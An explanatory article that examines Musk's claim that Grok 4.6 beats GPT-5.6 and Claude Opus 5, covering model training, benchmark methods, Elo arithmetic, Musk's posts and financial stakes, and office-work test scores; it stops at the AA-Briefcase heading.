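# Elon Musk's claim that Grok 4.6 outperforms GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5

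## What are Grok 4.6, GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5?

Grok 4.6, GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5 are large language models, which are programs that learn statistical patterns from very large amounts of text and then respond to requests with text, computer code or commands to other software. Three American companies released them in the summer of 2026. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, released GPT-5.6 to the public on July 9. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5 on July 24, and SpaceXAI, the AI unit of Elon Musk's rocket company SpaceX, released Grok 4.6 on August 12. All three companies have since released newer models.

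Musk promoted Grok 4.6 as better than both GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5. The comparison is hard to define precisely because GPT-5.6 is a family of three models, Anthropic sold a second leading model alongside Opus 5, and each of these models runs at several settings that affect its performance.

### SpaceXAI and its purchase of Cursor

Musk's AI company was called xAI for most of its existence. SpaceX bought it at the start of February 2026, and Fortune (2026) reported that the companies did not disclose the terms. SpaceX shares began trading on the Nasdaq on June 12, after a sale that raised about $75 billion and that Michigan Public (2026) called the biggest initial public offering in history. On July 6 the AI unit announced its new name, SpaceXAI, on X, the social network it also owns (Gizmodo, 2026). The legal entity is still XAI LLC, which does business as SpaceXAI.

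The company also bought Cursor, a programming assistant from the San Francisco startup Anysphere. A programmer describes a change in ordinary words, and Cursor uses an AI model to write or debug the code. In April 2026 SpaceX said that it had the right either to buy Cursor or to pay $10 billion for the two to work together. In mid-June it chose to buy, for $60 billion, and WTOP (2026) reported that the deal would close in the third quarter. It closed on August 14, according to the regulatory filing that Advisor Perspectives' *SpaceX Completes Its $60 Billion Cursor Acquisition* (2026) is based on. That was two days after Grok 4.6 came out, though some launch coverage dates the purchase to June, when SpaceX had only agreed to it.

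Those two days mattered little because the companies had been training models together for months, as SpaceX said in a June statement carried by Fortune (2026). Grok 4.5, which SpaceXAI released on July 8, came out of that joint work, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). Cursor announced Grok 4.6 on its own site as a release "together with SpaceXAI".

Axios' *Musk and Zuck make AI comebacks* placed SpaceX among the companies long stuck in AI's second tier, below OpenAI and Anthropic, and Advisor Perspectives noted its limited adoption by businesses and a series of job cuts. SpaceXAI did have computing capacity, and according to Axios, it trained Grok 4.5 on the same capacity it was leasing to Anthropic and Google.

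### What SpaceXAI built Grok 4.6 to do

SpaceXAI's *Introducing Grok 4.6* (2026) describes the model as intended for long-running agents and for more ambitious interactive and visual work. An agent is a model that works through a task in many steps, using tools such as a web browser or a terminal (a window for typed commands) and choosing each step based on the last. For example, an agent can open a spreadsheet, fix it and check the totals, instead of only explaining how to fix it as a chatbot would. SpaceXAI's examples range from researching a topic to turning a product idea into a working application.

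SpaceXAI's *Grok 4.6 Model Card* (2026) gives the fullest description of Grok 4.6. A model card is a document in which a developer describes a model's training, test results and safeguards. This one places Grok 4.6 in a "1.5T-scale" family, which presumably means about 1.5 trillion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. The model takes text and images and produces text. SpaceXAI calls it its most capable model so far.

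At launch, programmers could use Grok 4.6 in Cursor, in SpaceXAI's own coding agent Grok Build, or through an API, which lets other software send requests to the model. Office workers could use it in add-ins for Microsoft Word, PowerPoint and Excel. The consumer Grok chatbot did not yet include it. SpaceXAI planned to bring the model to Grok's website, its phone apps and X later, so anyone who judged Grok 4.6 at launch by chatting with Grok on X was probably using a different model.

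### How SpaceXAI trained it

Training began with pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict the next piece of text across a huge collection. According to the SpaceXAI model card, the collection combined publicly available data, data the company generated itself and other data it had secured the rights to, with a cutoff of January 2026.

The next stage was supplemental training, which continues the model's general training on more narrowly chosen material. SpaceXAI ran this stage for longer than it had for Grok 4.5. The material included text that other models had generated to teach reasoning and advanced technical concepts, along with high-quality engineering data, some of it from as late as June 2026. SpaceXAI also improved the optimizer, the procedure that adjusts the model's parameters during training.

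According to a footnote in the model card, Grok 4.6 received supplemental training on anonymized records of work in Cursor, to improve its coding and its performance as an agent. SpaceXAI also cites CursorBench, Cursor's own coding test, whose tasks resemble work in its product. Even if no test tasks leaked into the training data, this training may well give Grok 4.6 an edge on CursorBench that may not carry over to other software.

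The third stage was supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate examples of requests paired with good responses. SpaceXAI used Grok 4.5 to generate new examples for this stage. Each was a trajectory, a record of an attempt at a task from the first step to the result. The examples covered science, software engineering and office work at several settings. Other models then automatically screened out the problematic ones.

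SiliconANGLE's *SpaceXAI releases flagship Grok 4.6 model with advanced reasoning capabilities* (2026) describes this kind of fine-tuning as mainly a way to get answers into a user-friendly format. It probably does more for an agent, since a trajectory also shows how to do a job, such as which file to open first or when to run the tests. However, the examples came from Grok 4.5, an older and weaker model. Filtering can keep the best of its attempts, but imitation alone is unlikely to make a new model much better than them.

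In reinforcement learning, the last stage, the model attempts a task, a scoring procedure rewards the result, and training makes the choices behind well-rewarded attempts more likely. SpaceXAI drew the rewards from human and synthetic signals. The model trained on agent tasks in office work and general coding, and in special environments for web development, computer-aided design and kernel optimization, which means speeding up the small programs that do a chip's heaviest calculations.

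SpaceXAI's launch post gave no figures for this account, so outsiders cannot tell how much longer the supplemental run was or which stage contributed most. Based on the description and the gap of only five weeks between the two releases, Grok 4.6 is plausibly Grok 4.5's underlying model with more training, but this is an inference.

### GPT-5.6 is three models

GPT-5.6 is a family of three OpenAI models. Sol is the flagship, Terra is a lower-cost model for everyday work, and Luna is the fastest and cheapest. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) explains that the number marks the generation and the names mark tiers, which the company can update on separate schedules. OpenAI opened the preview on June 26 to a small group of trusted partners. It limited access at the US government's request and said this should not become the norm. It released the family generally on July 9 with *GPT‑5.6*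 (2026), which promotes the models for coding, professional work, cybersecurity and science.

The name "GPT-5.6" refers to different models depending on where it is used. A developer who requests plain "gpt-5.6" through the API gets Sol, according to OpenAI's documentation page for the model, *GPT-5.6 Sol*. At launch, free users of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, got Terra. SpaceXAI used Sol in its own comparisons, which is the right choice for testing a flagship model because a win over Luna would give a buyer very little evidence about which company makes the best model.

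Users can set Sol's reasoning effort, which controls how much the model computes before it answers. There are six levels, from none to max, and the default is medium. At max, Sol has the most time to explore alternatives, run checks and revise its work. OpenAI also sells a mode called ultra, which by default runs four agents in parallel on the same job. A claim to beat GPT-5.6 could therefore be true of Sol at its default setting but false of Sol at max or in ultra mode.

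### Claude Opus 5 and Claude Fable 5

Claude Opus 5 succeeded Opus 4.8, and Anthropic designed it for daily use. *Introducing Claude Opus 5* (Willison, 2026) noted its arrival on July 24. Anthropic made it the default model on Claude Max and the strongest model on Claude Pro, two of its paid plans. It too has an effort setting, which lets users choose between cost and capability (Forlini, 2026, *Anthropic debuts Claude Opus 5 with feature that lets users toggle*).

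Opus was Anthropic's top line until June 9, when the company released Claude Fable 5, the first publicly available model in its more powerful Mythos class (Nolan, *Anthropic releases its first Mythos-class model to the public*, 2026). Fable 5 and the restricted Mythos 5 are the same model with different safeguards, according to Constellation Research's *Anthropic’s Claude Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026). When a user asks Fable 5 about a sensitive cybersecurity topic, Anthropic's system passes the question to Opus 4.8.

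Fable 5 does not beat Opus 5 at everything, so a model ahead of Fable 5 is not necessarily ahead of Opus 5. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5* describes Opus 5 as close to Fable 5 in general intelligence, but claims that it has the best results of any model on some tests of coding and office work.

The results table in SpaceXAI's launch post compares Grok 4.6 with GPT-5.6 Sol and Fable 5 but leaves out Opus 5, which had been on sale for 19 days by then. Someone who read only the launch post would therefore see how Grok 4.6 compared with a Claude model, but not with Opus 5. The longer model card, which SpaceXAI revised on August 17, does include Opus 5.

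The model card also labels its Fable 5 results "with fallback", which means that another Claude model, usually a weaker one, takes over when Fable 5's safety filters block a request. Some of those results may therefore include the other model's work.

### How to read a test result

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare models. The rule matters as much as the tasks. On many coding benchmarks, the tester runs the model's code and measures the share of tasks it completes. On the Legal Agent Benchmark, agents do legal work using a client's files and get credit only when the work meets every item on an expert checklist. A memo that meets 29 of 30 items gets the same score as a blank page. A model with a low score can therefore still produce a good deal of usable work, and two models with very different scores may differ mostly in how often they miss one last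 item.

Models read and write in tokens, units of text that are often part of a word. Their makers bill by the token, so the number of tokens a model uses affects both its cost and its speed. The context window, the amount of text a model can handle at once, is also measured in tokens. Grok 4.6 has a window of 500,000 tokens, according to AWS (2026), Amazon's cloud computing business. GPT-5.6 Sol has a window of 1,050,000 tokens.

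Reasoning effort complicates every comparison, because more of it usually means more tokens and often a better answer. OpenAI acknowledged this in its safety documentation for the GPT-5.6 preview, which plots performance across effort levels instead of giving one score. Effort levels also differ between companies. Grok 4.6 has four, the highest being extra high, while Sol has a max level above extra high. SpaceXAI's launch table shows Grok 4.6 at high and its two rivals at max. The labels suggest that this puts Grok at a disadvantage, but nobody outside the companies can say whether one company's "high" uses more or less computation than another's.

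Test results also depend on the harness, the software that gives a model tools and instructions during a test. It controls, for example, which commands an agent can run and how much of its earlier work stays in view. A poor harness can make a good model fail. The harnesses in SpaceXAI's model card vary from test to test. For DeepSWE, a test of long software engineering tasks, Grok 4.6 ran in mini-swe-agent, which is not SpaceXAI's product. For SWE-Marathon, a test of programming jobs that can last hours, Grok 4.6 ran in Grok Build and the rivals ran in their own makers' harnesses. The second arrangement is closer to what a customer buys, but it compares packages of model and software, and either part may contribute to a win.

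Some benchmarks have no natural percentage. There is no single correct slide deck or market analysis, so a grader looks at two models' work on the same task and picks the better one. After many such comparisons, a rating system gives each model an Elo score, a method that chess made familiar. The gap between two ratings predicts how often the higher-rated model wins:

expected win rate = 1 / (1 + 10^(−gap/400))

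With no gap, the power of ten equals 1 and the expected win rate is one half. A gap of 400 points makes it 1/10, which gives 1/1.1, or about 91%. The steps between are smaller than the ratings may suggest:

| Gap in Elo points | Expected win rate of the higher-rated model |
| --- | --- |
| 10 | 51% |
| 25 | 54% |
| 50 | 57% |
| 100 | 64% |
| 200 | 76% |
| 400 | 91% |

Elo predictions depend only on the difference between two models' ratings. Adding 500 points to every model would change no prediction, so ratings from different benchmarks can't be compared. The formula also ignores how much better the winning work was, so a model that wins every comparison narrowly gets a higher rating than one that wins half of them by a wide margin. When a company ranks its model first on an Elo scale, a lead of 10 or 25 points means the second-ranked model still wins almost half of the comparisons between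 them.

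## What did Musk say about Grok 4.6?

Musk supposedly said in October 2026 that Grok 4.6 outperforms GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5. There appears to be no public record of the statement in English or Chinese, so its wording, date and setting are unknown, as is any benchmark he may have cited. He made his documented comparisons on X in August, in the days after Grok 4.6's release.

The closest post from October is about a newer model, Grok 4.7. On October 4, Musk wrote that it ranked first on the AA Cyber Index, a cybersecurity ranking from the independent testing firm Artificial Analysis, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Grok 4.7 Takes the Top Spot on Artificial Analysis' Cyber Index* (2026). He was quoting another X account, @XFreeze, which listed Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra among the models Grok 4.7 had beaten. OpenAI and Anthropic had both released newer models by then,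 so an October claim about beating GPT-5.6 and Opus 5 would have been somewhat out of date.

### The August posts

On August 12, the day Grok 4.6 came out, Musk posted that it "is objectively #1 when considering intelligence, speed & cost", as Terzo reported in *SpaceX Just Unveiled Grok 4.6* (2026). Within two hours of the release, he had shared about ten posts praising the model, according to *Grok 4.6一夜追平OpenAI，马斯克打了一场翻身仗* (2026) from the Chinese financial news outlet 第一财经.

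Musk did not name GPT-5.6 or Opus 5 in the "objectively #1" post. He implied that Grok 4.6 was ahead of both, but he was ranking models on intelligence, speed and cost combined. He did not write that Grok 4.6 was the most intelligent model, and the evidence available that day would not have supported that claim. Artificial Analysis had already posted results on X that put Grok 4.6 level with GPT-5.6 Sol and slightly behind Opus 5 on its Intelligence Index, a composite of nine benchmarks (*Grok 4.6 returns SpaceXAI to the intelligence frontier*, 2026).

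SpaceXAI was more careful than Musk, writing in its launch post only that Grok 4.6 "matches" GPT-5.6 Sol on that index. Bada (2026), in *Grok 4.6 s'invite à la table d'OpenAI et d'Anthropic*, warned that SpaceXAI had chosen, compiled and published the launch figures itself. The warning is fair, although SpaceXAI says it took its competitors' numbers from their published documents or from benchmark leaderboards. If the launch chart makes Grok 4.6 look better than it is, the likely cause is the choice of tests and rivals, since the chart omits Opus 5, which had the highest score on the index.

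Musk's forecast for his next model also suggests that he saw limits in Grok 4.6. Axios reported on August 13 that he expected Grok 4.7 in three to four weeks and predicted that it would "exceed all current models". He would have had little reason to promise this if he thought Grok 4.6 already exceeded them. Asked about the recent gains at SpaceX and Meta, John Belton, a portfolio manager at Gabelli Funds, told Axios that he wouldn't say the two companies had caught up to OpenAI or Anthropic.

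Musk reportedly sounded gloomier still in private. He gave his first talk to Cursor's whole staff on or around August 15, just after the Cursor purchase closed. The Information covered the talk in *Inside Musk’s First Address to Cursor*, whose headline also includes the words "Grok Is Falling Behind". According to Gizmodo's summary of the story, the account came from five anonymous insiders. Musk reportedly told the staff that Tesla and SpaceX were "dominant" in their industries while his AI company had "fallen behind", and that he wasn't used to losing.

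This does not strictly contradict the August 12 post. A company can sell the best-value model and still trail in research or revenue, and a new boss may exaggerate how far behind the company is to motivate his staff. The account also relies on anonymous sources. But if it is accurate, Musk probably did not believe Grok 4.6 had put his company ahead of OpenAI and Anthropic.

On August 20 Musk shared an @XFreeze post about a different ranking, the Artificial Analysis Agentic Index, on which Grok 4.6 had tied with Opus 5 for first place, ahead of GPT-5.6 Sol. *Grok 4.6 ties Claude Opus 5 atop the Agentic AI benchmark* (2026), from 24/7 Wall St., shows that he added only the words "Grok 4.6" and a link. By sharing the post he in a sense endorsed its result, but that result was a win over GPT-5.6 Sol and only a tie with Opus 5.

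He was more explicit the next day: "Grok 4.6 on extra high thinking mode now achieves #1 score on CursorBench!" 24/7 Wall St.'s *Grok 4.6 tops CursorBench at $2.81 per task, far below rivals* (2026) includes the @XFreeze table he was quoting. Of the documented posts, this one comes closest to the October claim, because the table has Grok 4.6 less than a point ahead of Opus 5 and a few points ahead of GPT-5.6 Sol.

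Musk's own sentence is about one coding test, CursorBench, and GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5 are named only in the table he quoted. CursorBench is Cursor's own test, and Musk's company had owned Cursor for a week when he announced the result.

### Three claims that are easy to confuse

The claim that Grok 4.6 outperforms GPT-5.6 and Opus 5 could mean that it is better overall, that it scored higher on a particular test, or that it offers more for the money. Each of these would require different evidence.

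The hardest claim to prove is that a model is better overall. A tester who sells none of the models would need to pick a wide range of tasks before seeing any results, run every model at its best setting, and find a lead larger than the uncertainty in the scores. Grok 4.6 would need such a lead over each rival, because it could beat GPT-5.6 Sol and still lose to Opus 5. Even then, the result would depend on how much each kind of task counts. An index that gave half its weight to programming could easily rank these models differently from one built mostly on office work.

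A claim about a named test is much easier to check, but readers still need the score, the test version, the effort settings, the harness and some idea of the margin of error. Musk's CursorBench post does fairly well, since he named the test and the effort setting, and the table gave the version and the rivals' settings. But the table has no margin of error, which matters because less than one point separates first and third place.

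It would be a mistake to add up several such wins and conclude that the model is better overall, because Musk chose which results to share. Suppose that four models are equally good and that luck alone decides which of them comes first on each of ten tests. The chance that a given model comes first at least once is

1 − (3/4)^10 ≈ 94%

Real benchmarks overlap in what they measure, so a model does not get ten independent chances, and the true figure would be lower. Still, a company with a competitive model and a dozen public rankings to choose from can usually find a favorable result to post.

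A buyer judging value for money needs to know the cost of a finished job, not just the price per token, because one model may use several times as many tokens as another and failed attempts also cost money. 虎嗅网's *Grok 4.6上了牌桌，马斯克还差一部《奥德赛》* (2026), an analysis on a Chinese business site, similarly argues that customers need a model that finishes the task reliably, so companies now compete on the success rate and total cost of a task.

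A made-up example shows how much this can matter. Model A costs $1 per attempt and succeeds 60% of the time, while model B costs $4 and succeeds 90% of the time. A person has to redo every failed job by hand. The average cost of getting a job done is the price of the attempt plus the chance of failure times the cost of redoing the work:

| Cost of redoing a failed job | Model A | Model B |
| --- | --- | --- |
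| $5 | $3.00 | $4.50 |
| $10 | $5.00 | $5.00 |
| $20 | $9.00 | $6.00 |

The cheaper model is the better value only when mistakes cost little to fix; otherwise, the more expensive one is. The models themselves are the same in every row.

Musk's "objectively #1" ranking combines intelligence, speed and cost, which requires deciding how many dollars and how many seconds a point of intelligence is worth. Musk gave no such weights. Grok 4.6 would come first under any weights only if it were at least as good as every other model on all three measures, and Opus 5 scored higher on intelligence. A customer who cares only about intelligence would be better off with Opus 5.

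The investor Gavin Baker made a stronger version of the value argument on the same day. In a post that Terzo quotes, he wrote that Grok 4.6 offers "roughly the same performance as Fable 5 Max at an 85% discount" and called it "Pareto dominant", an economics term for an option that is at least as good as another on every measure and better on at least one.

Baker's discount refers to token prices, which are clearly lower for Grok 4.6. On performance, Fable 5 scored one point higher than Grok 4.6 on the Intelligence Index. A gap that small may well be noise, so "roughly the same" is reasonable, but that doesn't establish that Grok 4.6 strictly dominates Fable 5. The case for strict dominance over Opus 5 is even weaker, because Baker did not mention that model and it scored two points above Grok 4.6.

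Artificial Analysis made the weaker claim that Grok 4.6 is on the Pareto frontier of intelligence and cost per task, which means that no other model beat it on both. Several models can be on the frontier, and the model with the highest score always is, whatever it costs, unless another model ties its score for less. So Grok 4.6 could be an excellent buy, and Opus 5 could still be the right choice for many customers.

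### How Musk's earlier comparisons held up

Musk had been comparing Grok with its rivals for at least a year before these posts. On the whole, his concessions have proved more accurate than his boasts.

In August 2025, hours after OpenAI launched GPT-5, Musk wrote that "Grok 4 Heavy was smarter 2 weeks ago than GPT5 is now", according to Fox Business' *Musk jabs at OpenAI*. Grok 4 Heavy was the most powerful version of Grok 4, which xAI had released a month earlier and was advertising as the most intelligent model in the world. Musk cited no test in the passage Fox Business quotes, and no independent comparison seems to have settled which model was smarter.

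Musk's claim would have been hard to test anyway because of how he worded it. He compared GPT-5 with Grok 4 Heavy as it had been two weeks earlier, and said it was "already a lot better" by the time he posted. The claim may have been true, but outside testers could not check it because they can only run the version available at the time.

The next month Musk wrote, "Winning was never in the set of possible outcomes for Anthropic." He took this back less than a year later.

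By early 2026, Musk already conceded that he expected xAI's Grok 4.20 to trail Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 in programming. His engineers had reason to know how good Claude was, since xAI had access to it until Anthropic cut xAI off. Storyboard18's *Anthropic blocks xAI from using Claude, deepening rivalry in the AI race* (2026) covered that decision in January.

xAI had reportedly been doing more than using Claude to write code. According to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's xAI reportedly trained its coding models on Claude outputs*, which relays reporting by The Information, xAI spent months on distillation, which means training one model on the answers of another. After Anthropic revoked official access, xAI engineers reportedly continued through personal accounts and an intermediary service. The same report describes a pretraining team of fewer than five people and the departure of four leaders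 of xAI's coding work within months. If this is right, Musk's estimate of Grok 4.20 was simply realistic.

There is little independent evidence on Grok 4.20, but a later model, Grok 4.3, gives some idea of where xAI stood. In May it ranked only 17th on the Intelligence Index, as 第一财经 noted, well behind the leading models from OpenAI and Anthropic. Three months later, Grok 4.6 scored 23 points higher. The index covers much more than programming, so it is an indirect check on what Musk said, but Grok 4.3's ranking is consistent with it.

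In April, Bloomberg's *Musk Makes $60 Billion Gamble After xAI Slips Behind in Coding* (2026) reported that some SpaceX engineers had been slow to adopt Grok for technical work because it was less effective than rival tools, and that some xAI employees were using alternatives such as Claude for coding. Bloomberg's sources were anonymous and were describing an older version of Grok, and "some" could mean a handful of people. The report helps explain why Musk wanted Cursor, but it is almost no evidence of whether Grok 4.6 was better than Opus 5 four months later.

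Musk's tone changed with Grok 4.5. "It is an Opus-class model, but faster, more token-efficient and lower cost," he wrote on July 8, in a post quoted in Axios' *Musk's SpaceXAI releases new model, Grok 4.5* (2026). He presumably meant Opus 4.8, the version in the company's launch chart. SpaceXAI claimed that Grok 4.5 beat Opus 4.8 on several benchmarks, but not that it beat the largest and latest models from OpenAI and Anthropic, which Musk said he expected to pass soon.

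"Opus-class" was a loose but reasonable description. Washington Examiner's *Elon Musk admits rival Anthropic is AI front-runner* (2026) reported the day after the launch that Artificial Analysis rated Grok 4.5 the "top non-Anthropic model", with three Anthropic models above it. OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to the public the same day, and in August SpaceXAI's own chart showed GPT-5.6 Sol five points ahead of Grok 4.5 on the Intelligence Index.

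The claim of "lower cost" was correct for list prices, but only in comparison with Opus. SpaceXAI charged $2 per million input tokens and $6 per million output tokens for Grok 4.5, against $5 and $25 for Opus 4.8. GPT-5.6 Luna was cheaper than Grok 4.5 on input and the same price on output.

By July 9, the day after his new Grok came out, Musk had made his clearest concession. "I was clearly wrong about Anthropic," he wrote on X. "They are obviously currently the leader in AI." He added that no company had released a model as good as Mythos or Fable, and that Anthropic would undoubtedly have a second Mythos ready soon.

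Musk's concession that Anthropic led was consistent with the rankings. Anthropic had the top three models on the Artificial Analysis list in July. When Grok 4.6 came out five weeks later, Anthropic still had the top two on the Intelligence Index, Opus 5 and Fable 5. Musk had conceded the lead before Opus 5 was released. He did not withdraw the concession in the August posts described above, and "objectively #1 when considering intelligence, speed & cost" is compatible with it, since one company can lead in capability while another offers better value.

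### What Musk stood to gain

Musk has a financial interest in what people think of Grok. SpaceX's market value passed $2 trillion after it went public in June, which briefly made him the world's first trillionaire. In early July, Washington Examiner cited a Forbes estimate of nearly $952 billion for his fortune. The return on much of SpaceX's spending now depends on the success of its AI business. Its AI unit spent $23.6 billion on capital projects in the first half of 2026, more than 80% of the company's total, according to 虎嗅网. SpaceX also paid for Cursor entirely in stock, so its market value matters for acquisitions.

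Terzo noted on August 12 that Anthropic was reportedly planning to go public in September or early October, and that OpenAI had filed confidentially to do the same. Both needed to persuade investors that they could earn good margins on their models. If investors believe the claim that Grok 4.6 offers similar quality for far less money, it helps SpaceX and hurts two companies about to compete with it for capital.

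But Musk also makes money from Anthropic. SpaceX leases Anthropic more than 300 megawatts of computing capacity, or over 220,000 Nvidia chips, at the Colossus 1 data center. eWeek's *Elon Musk Says He Was Wrong About Anthropic, Calls It AI Leader* (2026) took the terms from SpaceX's S-1, the filing a company makes before selling shares to the public in the United States. Anthropic agreed to pay about $1.25 billion a month through May 2029, though either side can end the deal with 90 days' notice.

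That comes to $15 billion a year, about a third of what the AI unit would spend annually on capital projects at its pace from the first half of 2026. In May, Digitimes was already calling Anthropic Musk's biggest customer. But Anthropic also has other suppliers. It has committed $200 billion to Google's cloud services and chips and more than $100 billion to Amazon's over the next decade, so SpaceX can't assume it will keep Anthropic's business.

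The lease makes Musk's praise of Anthropic somewhat less disinterested than it looks, since he has good reason to speak well of such a large tenant, whatever he thinks of its models. He wrote the July post in reply to a user who said Musk could "kill" Anthropic if he wanted to. Musk answered that he would never cut the company off in a way that hurt it badly, and mentioned that Tesla had opened its patents and charging network to competitors. According to eWeek, his tone toward Anthropic had been softening since the two companies announced the deal in May, when he said that nobody he met there had set off his "evil detector".

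Musk's interests partly conflict. If Grok wins customers from Claude, SpaceX earns more from its own models, but its biggest tenant, Anthropic, may need less capacity. If Claude keeps growing, SpaceX can keep collecting rent. The two businesses also compete for the same machines, and Axios pointed out in July that SpaceXAI may eventually have to choose between using its capacity and leasing it out.

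虎嗅网 argues that SpaceX can profit from the whole chain, from data centers to finished products, only if Grok stays among the leading models, and that otherwise the company will be left renting out very expensive data centers. This suggests that Musk would prefer Grok to stay among the leaders. His claims about Grok 4.6 could still be true, but his word adds little to the test results, especially those from testers with no stake in SpaceX.

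## Which model scores best on general and office-work tests?

Claude Opus 5 has the best overall record on these tests. Grok 4.6 trails it on the broadest ones and is level with or slightly ahead of GPT-5.6 Sol. Grok did beat both rivals on a banking test. Sol passed only 2.5% of tasks on a legal test.

Most of the evidence comes from Artificial Analysis, which runs the models itself instead of copying scores from their makers, though it does work with them. Artificial Analysis' *Opus 5* (2026) mentions that the firm helped Anthropic evaluate the model before release. SpaceXAI presumably gave it early access to Grok 4.6 too, since Artificial Analysis published a long set of results for that model on launch day. Nothing suggests that this changed either model's scores.

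### How the Intelligence Index works

The Intelligence Index is a weighted average of nine benchmarks. Artificial Analysis revises it often, and version 4.1.1 was current when Grok 4.6 came out. Artificial Analysis (2026) published the weights in June, and the August update left them alone:

| Benchmark | What the model has to do | Weight |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GDPval-AA v2 | Produce office work from 44 occupations | 20% |
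| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | Complete technical jobs by typing commands | 16% |
| τ³-Banking | Handle customer requests at a financial company | 14% |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Answer very hard academic questions | 12% |
| AA-Omniscience | Recall facts (8%) and avoid false answers (4%) | 12% |
| SciCode | Write Python code for scientific problems | 8% |
| GPQA Diamond | Answer graduate-level science questions | 6% |
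| AA-LCR | Reason across about 100,000 tokens of documents | 6% |
| CritPt | Solve research-level physics problems | 6% |

The first three benchmarks all test agents, and together they make up half of the index. This favors Grok 4.6, whose strongest results are on agentic work rather than "static reasoning", according to Artificial Analysis (2026). An index that gave more weight to science would probably rank Grok lower.

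Eight of the benchmarks produce percentages, which are easy to average. GDPval-AA v2 produces an Elo score, so Artificial Analysis first converts it to a 0–100 scale:

converted score = 100 × (Elo − 500) / 2000

Grok 4.6's rating of 1753 converts to 62.7, and Opus 5's July rating of 1861 converts to 68.1. At a weight of 20%, this 5.4-point difference adds about 1.1 points to Opus 5's lead on the index, so this office-work test accounts for roughly half of that lead.

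### Is a two-point lead meaningful?

On August 12, Opus 5 had 63 points, Claude Fable 5 had 62, and Grok 4.6 and GPT-5.6 Sol had 61 each. Artificial Analysis ran Grok at high effort and the other three models at max effort.

Artificial Analysis calculates 95% confidence intervals for its Elo ratings, but its methodology page gives no margin of error for the overall index. The way it describes results gives some idea of what it considers a real difference. In July, it called Opus 5 and Fable 5 "effectively tied" when they were one point apart, and Opus 5 "ahead" of Sol when the gap was two points.

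That seems about right, though two points is close to the limit of what the index can detect. The published scores are whole numbers, so the true gap between a 63 and a 61 could be anything from just over one point to just under three. Some of the benchmarks are also small. τ³-Banking has 97 tasks, and for a model that succeeds about half the time, the standard error from the choice of tasks is at most

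√(0.5 × 0.5 / 97) ≈ 5 percentage points

At a weight of 14%, that is 0.7 points on the index from a single benchmark. Part of this luck cancels out when comparing the models because they all faced the same tasks, but the other benchmarks add more noise. A one-point gap is therefore not informative, and a two-point gap is probably real, though small.

The choice of grader doesn't seem to explain Opus 5's lead over Sol. On August 6, Artificial Analysis (2026) switched three of the benchmarks to a newer grading model and updated τ³-Banking. Opus 5 went from 61 to 63, Fable 5 from 60 to 62 and Sol from 59 to 61, so the gaps between them stayed the same. Scores in articles from before and after the change aren't directly comparable. Opus 5's July score and Grok 4.6's August score are both 61, but they don't show a tie because they come from different versions of the index.

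Opus 5 does not lead every part of the index. It scored 53% on Humanity's Last Exam, in line with Fable 5. On the CritPt physics problems, it scored below both Sol and GPT-5.6 Terra, OpenAI's lower-cost model. Its hallucination rate, which measures how often a model gives a wrong answer when it should have said it did not know, was 50%, up 14 points from Opus 4.8. A user who mostly asks factual questions might reasonably prefer another model.

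Grok and Sol tied on the index, but Grok scored higher on GDPval-AA v2 and τ³-Banking, which together make up 34% of it. Sol must therefore have scored higher overall on the remaining tests, most likely on science and factual knowledge. So Grok 4.6 is probably better than Sol at office tasks and worse at hard academic questions.

### Scores on the office-work tests

The first two rows below are Elo scores, and the rest are percentages. A dash means SpaceXAI, the source of the other scores in that row, gave no figure for Opus 5.

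| Test | Grok 4.6 | GPT-5.6 Sol | Claude Opus 5 | Claude Fable 5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GDPval-AA v2 | 1753 | 1728 | 1861 | 1741 |
| AA-Briefcase | 1577 | 1502 | 1720 | 1574 |
| τ³-Banking | 50.7% | below 50.7% | below 50.7% | below 50.7% |
| APEX-Agents | 57.5% | 56.7% | — | 59.2% |
| Harvey LAB | 15.8% | 2.5% | — | 11.3% |

The Opus 5 ratings are from July 24 and the others are from August 12. The difference in dates matters a little because Elo ratings change as a tester adds models and comparisons. Fable 5's rating on GDPval-AA v2, for example, was 1818 in June, 1747 in late July and 1741 in August. Opus 5 may have lost a few points by the time Grok 4.6 came out, but Artificial Analysis still ranked it first on both Elo tests.

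### GDPval-AA v2

OpenAI built GDPval, a set of professional tasks from 44 occupations in important parts of the American economy. Artificial Analysis uses the 220 tasks OpenAI has made public. The model gets an assignment and any reference files, then works as an agent for up to 250 turns. It can search the web, view images and run code, and it must submit finished files such as a spreadsheet or a report.

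Every model runs in Stirrup, Artificial Analysis' own harness, so no company can use software built around its own model. For each comparison, Artificial Analysis then draws an AI judge from a panel of three models. The judge sees two anonymous submissions for the same task and picks the better one.

The November version of the test uses judge models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Artificial Analysis switched to newer versions of the judges in September, so the August judges were probably older models from the same companies. If judges favor models from their own company, Grok would be at a disadvantage, because no Grok model was on the panel. The effect is probably small, because Artificial Analysis found very little of this favoritism when it checked a panel that included a Grok model on a later legal test.

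Grok 4.6 scored 25 points more than Sol, which gives it an expected win rate of about 54%, counting a tie as half a win for each side. Most users would struggle to notice that difference. The estimate assumes that the test uses the standard Elo scale, which it appears to do. When Claude Opus 4.6 led a rival by nearly 150 points on an earlier version, Artificial Analysis (2026) put the implied win rate at about 70%, which matches the standard formula.

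Opus 5's July rating was 108 points above Grok's and 133 above Sol's, so it would be expected to win about 65% of comparisons with Grok and 68% with Sol. Grok's 12-point lead over Fable 5 is very small, and Artificial Analysis treats those two models as statistically indistinguishable.

Effort settings can matter more than the choice of company. Opus 5's ratings on this test span 407 points from low to max effort, so Opus 5 at max would beat Opus 5 at low about 91% of the time. Grok 4.6 at high would also easily beat Opus 5 at low. A claim that Grok "beats Opus 5" at office work could therefore be true for a customer who keeps Opus 5 on a cheap setting.

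The Elo ratings are a weak basis for comparing models with people. The scale sets human experts at 1000, so Grok 4.6's rating, taken literally, means that its work would beat an expert's in about 99% of comparisons, and the same is true of its rivals. But the ratings reflect AI judges' preferences between finished files, and the Elo formula is not very reliable across a gap of 750 points.

### AA-Briefcase

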